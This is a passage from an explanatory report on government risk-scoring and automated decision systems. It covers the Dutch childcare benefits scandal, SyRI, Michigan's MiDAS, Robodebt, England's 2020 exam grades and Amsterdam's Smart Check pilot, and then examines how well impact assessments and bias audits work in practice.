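Parents in the Netherlands pay for daycare and claim part of the cost back from the tax authority. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, the government gave the authority a larger budget in 2013 on condition that it reduce fraud, and the authority soon adopted a risk model. The model was trained on earlier claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. It scored new claims, and staff examined the ones with the highest scores. One input was whether the parent had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and unlawful.

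The score did the most damage through the investigation that followed, when the authority often stopped payments and parents had to prove that their claims were right. If they could not show that they had paid their full share of the daycare bill, they lost the whole benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could document only €800 of a €1,000 contribution might have to repay all €10,000. Some debts reached six figures. Couples separated, and some parents killed themselves.

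The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, most of them from immigrant backgrounds. The model was only one of the ways families came under investigation. When investigators suspected a childminding agency, they also treated all its customers as suspects. In 2017, one such case, involving more than 200 families, was the first to attract the national ombudsman's attention. Random selection would have spread the investigations more evenly, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have faced a ruinous debt.

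Parents who went to court mostly lost. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 and later admitted it had done so for too long. A lawyer for some of the families, two newsrooms and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later.

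The state cancelled debts and promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents. Many of them waited years for a decision on their full losses, because officials had to reconstruct families' cases one at a time.

### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch public bodies pool records on people's work, benefits, taxes and other matters, and flagged people for investigation. The government used it only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households. A coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation.

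The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but it ruled against the state under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a fair balance between such an aim and the intrusion. The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check what the system did, and neither could the people it flagged. The law did not require anyone to tell people they had been flagged. The judges also saw a risk that SyRI would link poverty or an immigrant background to fraud by accident, and they could not rule this out without seeing the model.

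The plaintiffs won without proving that SyRI had discriminated against anybody. The state had to justify the intrusion, and the system's secrecy counted against the state. Most discrimination law sets a much higher bar for people challenging a secret score, because it requires evidence of unequal treatment. The judgment ended SyRI, and the government did not appeal. There was nothing to repay because the case was about the system, not individual debts.

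The SyRI judgment had limited effect on later policy. It objected to missing safeguards, so the government could try again with a differently drafted law. OpenGlobalRights describes a further bill, which critics called "Super-SyRI", that would let agencies and private parties share even more data to combat serious crime. Parliament passed it in 2024.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) in October 2013. It compared what claimants had reported with what employers had reported and treated mismatches as suspicious, but did not estimate how likely someone was to commit fraud. It could then find a person guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

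Some mismatches came from the way MiDAS calculated weekly earnings. Employers report wages quarterly, but benefits depend on weekly earnings. MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when she correctly reported no earnings.

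The system then sent claimants a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information. They had ten days to reply, but the questions often went to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended, sometimes years earlier. If they did not reply, MiDAS found fraud. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, plus 12% interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

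Claimants, a trade union and legal aid lawyers sued in 2015, and the state stopped the fully automatic findings that year. It later reviewed 62,784 cases.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency wrongly accused about 44,000 people of fraud. (The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review.) The second row is useful evidence on human involvement, which many frameworks treat as the main safeguard. Cases that staff had seen were wrong about half as often, though these may have been different kinds of cases, and a 44% rate of wrongful accusations is still very bad.

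The state refunded about $21 million, but that did not undo the harm to people who had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Michigan's highest court did not rule until 2022 that they could sue the state for damages. The state then agreed to pay another $20 million.

### Robodebt was not a risk score

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which often appears in lists of harmful algorithms, used a formula rather than a prediction. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight, although benefits depend on what someone actually earned in each fortnight.

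Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half while earning nothing. His income averaged over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. He gets a bill for A$5,850 although he reported everything correctly. The same calculation would be right for somebody with a steady wage, so the error fell on students, casual workers and others who moved in and out of work, even though the calculation used no data identifying these groups.

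Staff had previously checked such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the government wrote to claimants and told them to explain the difference. If they did not respond, or could not find payslips from a job they had left years before, the government used the average to calculate the debt. Automation raised the number of discrepancies the agency pursued from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

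The government demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid, the government conceded that averaged income could not prove a debt. It promised refunds in 2020 and agreed to a class action settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned before it began that it might not be lawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

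None of the equity measures for risk scores would have detected the error in Robodebt. The scheme made no prediction that a reviewer could compare with an outcome, and its only input was an accurate figure for annual income. Checking a few hundred debts against payslips would have exposed the error, and so would asking whether the law allowed the calculation.

### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools, England cancelled its A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. Teachers' estimates were generous. They would have raised the share of A and A* grades from 25% to about 38% in a single year, which was unfair to pupils from other years. Ofqual therefore used a formula:

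1. It took the grades that the school's pupils had received in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

For example, if 10% of a school's past pupils had received an A and none an A*, the top two pupils in a class of 20 would get an A and nobody would get an A*, unless the adjustment changed this. The formula predicted the grades of the class as a whole, not of each pupil, so an exceptional pupil at a school with poor past results could do nothing to change the prediction.

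The method does not work for small classes, because the results of three past pupils are a poor guide to those of the next three. Ofqual therefore used teachers' estimates alone for classes of up to about five, a mixture of estimates and the formula for classes of up to about 15, and the formula alone for larger ones. This was statistically sensible, but it let pupils in small classes keep their teachers' generous grades. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the previous year, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

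On 13 August 2020, pupils learned that the formula had lowered 39% of the grades teachers had given, or about 280,000. Only schools could appeal, mainly over errors in the data, and they could not challenge the teachers' ranking of pupils. After protests, the government agreed on 17 August to give every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's. Some pupils had already lost their university places, so the government lifted its cap on student numbers, but some still had to wait a year.

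Ofqual defended the formula by saying that overall results were close to those of earlier years, including for poorer pupils. By the measure it chose, this was mostly true. Compared with teachers' estimates, the formula cut the share of pupils with a C or better by about 10 percentage points among the poorest and about 8 among the richest. Ofqual attributed the difference to more generous estimates for the poorest pupils. The pupils complained that their grades depended on earlier pupils at their school, which these averages don't show.

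### Data put to a new use

In most of these cases, officials took a measure that was useful for one purpose and used it for another. TIGER's moderate rating was first used to offer counselling and later to refuse a hearing. Annual income is suitable for calculating a tax bill but not a fortnightly benefit. A school's past results are a good guide to how the school will do next year but a poor guide to how its best pupil will do. A validation study of TIGER would not have revealed the problem, because the same errors became much more harmful once they could keep people in prison.

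The change of purpose often came with a shift in the burden of proof. Agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands treated their own calculation or suspicion as enough, and claimants had to find the evidence against it. This made the harm unequal in a way that error rates don't measure, because a person who had kept her payslips, spoke the language well and could afford a lawyer had a much better chance of escaping a false debt than someone without those advantages. Shifting the burden also hid the errors, since an agency that counts unanswered letters as confirmed debts will see a high success rate. Michigan learned how bad its record was only when it reviewed the cases.

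Appeals corrected individual cases but rarely changed the system. Some Australians challenged their debts before a tribunal, and from 2017 its members ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those decisions, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The claimants who appealed got their debts overturned, but the department kept sending the same letters to everyone else for more than two years.

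England's pupils had their grades corrected in four days. They all received their results on the same morning, they could compare them with their teachers' estimates, and many of their parents were people ministers listen to. Benefit claimants each got a letter on their own, often believed the mistake was theirs, and had no estimate to compare it with. Louisiana prisoners with a moderate rating can compare themselves with men like Allen, but the rule that separates them is set by law.

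## How assessment frameworks have worked in practice

Assessment frameworks are supposed to make agencies find errors like Robodebt's before they put a system into use. It is hard to tell whether the frameworks make systems fairer, because few agencies have followed most of the usual advice and then let outsiders examine the result. Amsterdam did both with a welfare screening model called Smart Check.

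### Building Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms.

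The model scored each application on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for them. It chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to investigators.

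The city's public entry for the tool in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, the IAMA human rights assessment, a general AI impact assessment and a security scan. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed Amsterdam's plan to use a risk assessment tool to check welfare applications for fraud. After the council first saw the plan in autumn 2021, the city reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. In March 2022 the council called on the city to end the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This was the council's main advice, but the city went ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme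 Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input on the tool's design and use.

### Choosing a measure of bias

Amsterdam officials chose to measure bias in their welfare fraud algorithm by the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, because they wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on this measure and three others.

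| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of everyone) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to find) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. With base rates that far apart, a model cannot equalise all these measures unless its predictions are nearly perfect.

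The city's fairness measure allows more inequality than it seems to. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would have met this measure while flagging 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 28% of the Dutch ones.

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

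The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Officials would not otherwise have known that the existing process was also biased.

### Correcting the model

To correct the bias against migrants, the data scientists gave some training records more weight than others. Suppose the records show a problem for 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a record and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups have 50 problem cases. Among applicants without a problem, counting each of the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25 and each of the 60 Western ones as 0.83 also gives both groups 50. The model is then less likely to treat traits that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

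This nearly equalized the false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, which was the measure the city had chosen. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications worth investigating.

The outside analysis showed that it also had drawbacks. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags grew. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this gap grew too. The city had not tested for bias based on parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, or those in certain neighbourhoods, and that this would be hard to notice.

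### The live pilot

The city used the corrected model on real applicants from April to July 2023, according to its register entry. It scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model's bias had reversed, it flagged more people than the city had hoped, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

| Stage | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
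|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Not corrected |
| Live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training records described people judged worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data overestimates how often people need investigating. As a rough illustration, if the two populations differed only in how common problems were, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of about 9%. The city could have fixed the excess of flags by raising the threshold.

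The reversal is harder to explain. The correction had raised the scores of Dutch and Western applicants relative to everyone else's, so it may have gone too far on new applicants, but it did not target sex. Chance may also explain some of the reversal. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, and the model flagged 200 of the 1,600 applicants, half of them wrongly. A 22% gap would then mean about 55 wrongly flagged women and 45 wrongly flagged men, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance more than a third of the time. Another year of applications at the same pace would have been just about enough to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

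Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted to keep testing for about that long, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

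### Two readings of the failure

The process arguably worked. The city tested for bias before and during the pilot, published what it was doing, and stopped after four months, whereas Rotterdam used a biased welfare model for four years without running its own test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regrets the decision to stop because the city went back to caseworkers whose errors it had measured but never corrected. The city has also repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials.

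The other reading is that testing could not have rescued the project because its aim was wrong. De Zwart told reporters that the city had used every responsible-AI tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the caseworkers discriminate, but she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and its own distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggests building an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

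The pilot doesn't show whether the aim was wrong. A model with a higher threshold and another year of data might have passed the city's test, but the council would still have objected. The city continued the project after impact assessments and approvals from privacy officials and Deloitte, and ended it because of the results by group from real applicants. Consultation changed the inputs but not the decision to build the tool, and elected council members heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, argued that whether profiling is justified is a political question that "you cannot put into a checkbox".

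Amsterdam's officials were also unusually willing to look for problems, so studies of many organisations give a better idea of what the frameworks achieve.

### How many assessments exist

Canada has required assessments of federal decision systems since 2020. In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems across departments. It lists 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the full register, in which few entries mention a completed impact assessment. The paper also cites a count by Western University's Starling Centre, which found public assessments for only about 12 (4%) of 303 automated government tools.

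These figures don't prove that departments broke the rules, because the directive covers only systems that make or support decisions about clients. About 86% of the systems on the register are for government employees to use, many for tasks such as translation and summarising documents. The directive also excludes some older systems. But the public cannot tell which of the missing assessments the directive required.

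Tools used by employees can also greatly affect the public. One system on the register helps border officers flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data. The register contains almost nothing about how officers interpret the system's flags. Chinook, a tool that immigration staff have used to process visa and permit applications, is not on the register under that name, although lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years.

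New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of hiring software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

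Nobody could tell how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law covers only software that replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor in the decision. Each employer decides whether its software does, so two companies using the same product can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer without a published audit may not use this kind of software, may have concluded that its software is exempt, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer is complying.

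City agencies' own tools get even less attention. Some of these agencies, such as the police, the education department and the child protection agency, make the same kinds of decisions as the tools in earlier sections. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found in a 2026 follow-up that the city still had no complete inventory of AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. Risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its latest yearly report documented a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is supposed to evaluate the agencies' tools and take complaints, was due by June 2026. By August the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing about the office's work.

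Memo M-25-21 gave US federal agencies until April 2026 to assess their high-impact AI. Agencies are allowed to keep the assessments private, so outsiders cannot check whether any agency compared error rates between groups.

### What the assessments measure

When organisations do publish an assessment, it often measures too little. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the Local Law 144 audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 62% of the audits, they could not identify the job for which the employer used the software.

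The most serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation, which the law allows. For example, suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45% of applicants known to be Black (90 of 200). The published impact ratio is 0.9. If the tool also rejected 50 applicants of unknown race who were all Black, it selected 90 of 250 Black applicants and the true ratio is 0.72. If it selected all 50, the true ratio is 1.12.

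Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that disclosed the number of missing people. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. That case is unlikely, since it puts everyone with missing data into one group. When the researchers assumed these people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the law allows if an employer has too few records. One auditor generated the scores with a random number function, and another's test data had identical selection rates for every group. Neither audit could show how the software treats people. An employer can also rely on an audit that pools other companies' data and includes little or none of the employer's own.

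The impact assessments that governments favour usually contain no such figures. *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits*, a 2026 paper from the Responsible AI Lab at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, reviews a few of them, including Canada's questionnaire, Ontario's human rights assessment and the international standard ISO 42001. It finds that they require general descriptions of fairness instead of quantitative tests, leave out meaningful input from the people affected, and pay little attention to what happens after launch. They also seldom measure benefits, so readers can't tell whether a system improves on what it replaced.

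The lab was introducing its own questionnaire, so it had a reason to emphasise the gaps in others. Its criticism still fits most of the frameworks, though the Council of Europe's method and Canada's questionnaire take account of consultation. The lab's questionnaire has 60 scored questions and includes fairness metrics. But it is meant for organisations to use on their own systems, so they still have an incentive to give themselves good scores.

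The Dutch IAMA, known in English as FRAIA, aims to get officials talking, and it does this well. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 trials at government bodies. Participants often arrived sceptical and left with a good impression, according to Privacy-Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten*. They valued the mix of legal, ethical and technical views, but some found the process slow and some of the questions less relevant. The evaluators said in a Government of the Netherlands interview, *FRAIA in Action* (2024), that participants were "always positively surprised".

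The evaluators were not independent. Utrecht University designed the IAMA, and *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025) discloses that the interior ministry paid the university's staff to help run the trials. Participants can also value a discussion that doesn't change how an algorithm treats claimants. Smart Check had an IAMA too. The university has since revised the method, and NL Digital Government presents the new version as a way to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for a rights assessment. Many more agencies may therefore use it from December 2027, although nobody has shown that it leads to fairer tools.

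### When an assessment finds a problem

Employers with an unfavourable audit have a reason to keep it private, since the risk of a lawsuit can easily outweigh Local Law 144's small fines. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two groups. It did not respond to the researchers, and may have removed the report because it had stopped using the software.

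This probably makes the published audits look better than the market as a whole. Of the 386 impact ratios that *Null Compliance* examined, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fail that test. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both studies can be right, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

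Enforcement has done little to change the incentives. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints, but when the state comptroller's office made test calls about hiring software, three quarters of them never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same set.

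The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the audits that the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it benefits from stricter enforcement.

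Public agencies have also kept using systems after unfavourable findings, as they did with Wisconsin's dropout score, Sweden's benefits model and PATTERN. No framework required Amsterdam to stop at a set level of bias either. Groot Wassink stopped because he expected to have to defend the results to the city council, a few years after the childcare benefits scandal brought down a government. An official in a place without that history might have given the team the extra year it requested.

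### What the documents make possible

Defenders of impact assessments argue that the paperwork creates a record that journalists, courts and auditors can use later, not that it makes a tool fair. There is better evidence for this use of the record than for assessments improving tools directly.

Amsterdam is the clearest case of outside testing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that reporters who had fought for a year or more to get similar files elsewhere received the city's code and documents at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on individual applicants, so the reporters wrote the tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent back only totals. This takes some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all its earlier results. But it let outsiders find the problem with parents, which the city's own assessments had missed, without the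 city releasing anyone's welfare file.

New York's law was weak, but it did lead to outside checks on employers and the city. Employers posted audits, researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union collected and listed them, and the city department used those lists to choose the 32 companies it reviewed. State auditors then checked the department's work and got it to promise changes. The process took two and a half years, and the department declined to fully investigate the possible violations that the auditors had found. Still, nobody could have shown that the department was missing possible violations without the posted documents.

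Audits and assessments are much less useful if people cannot find them. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so people could compare the two only if someone had saved the old one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository, a standard machine-readable format, and a requirement to keep old versions available. In the Netherlands, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) filed freedom-of-information requests to obtain ten municipalities' impact assessments and bias analyses.

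Das and colleagues' deeper objection is that a register can look like accountability while leaving out what people need to challenge a decision. The Canadian entries describe what each system does and how much time it saves, but few explain how staff are trained, how often the system is wrong or what an officer does with its output. Someone refused a visa would learn very little from such an entry about why.

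Documents can also be wrong. Amsterdam last edited Smart Check's register entry in September 2025, almost two years after it abandoned the tool. The entry is marked "out of use", but it still describes the pilot as under way and states that the model treats most groups more equally than staff do and is better at judging which applications to investigate. It omits the pilot's results.
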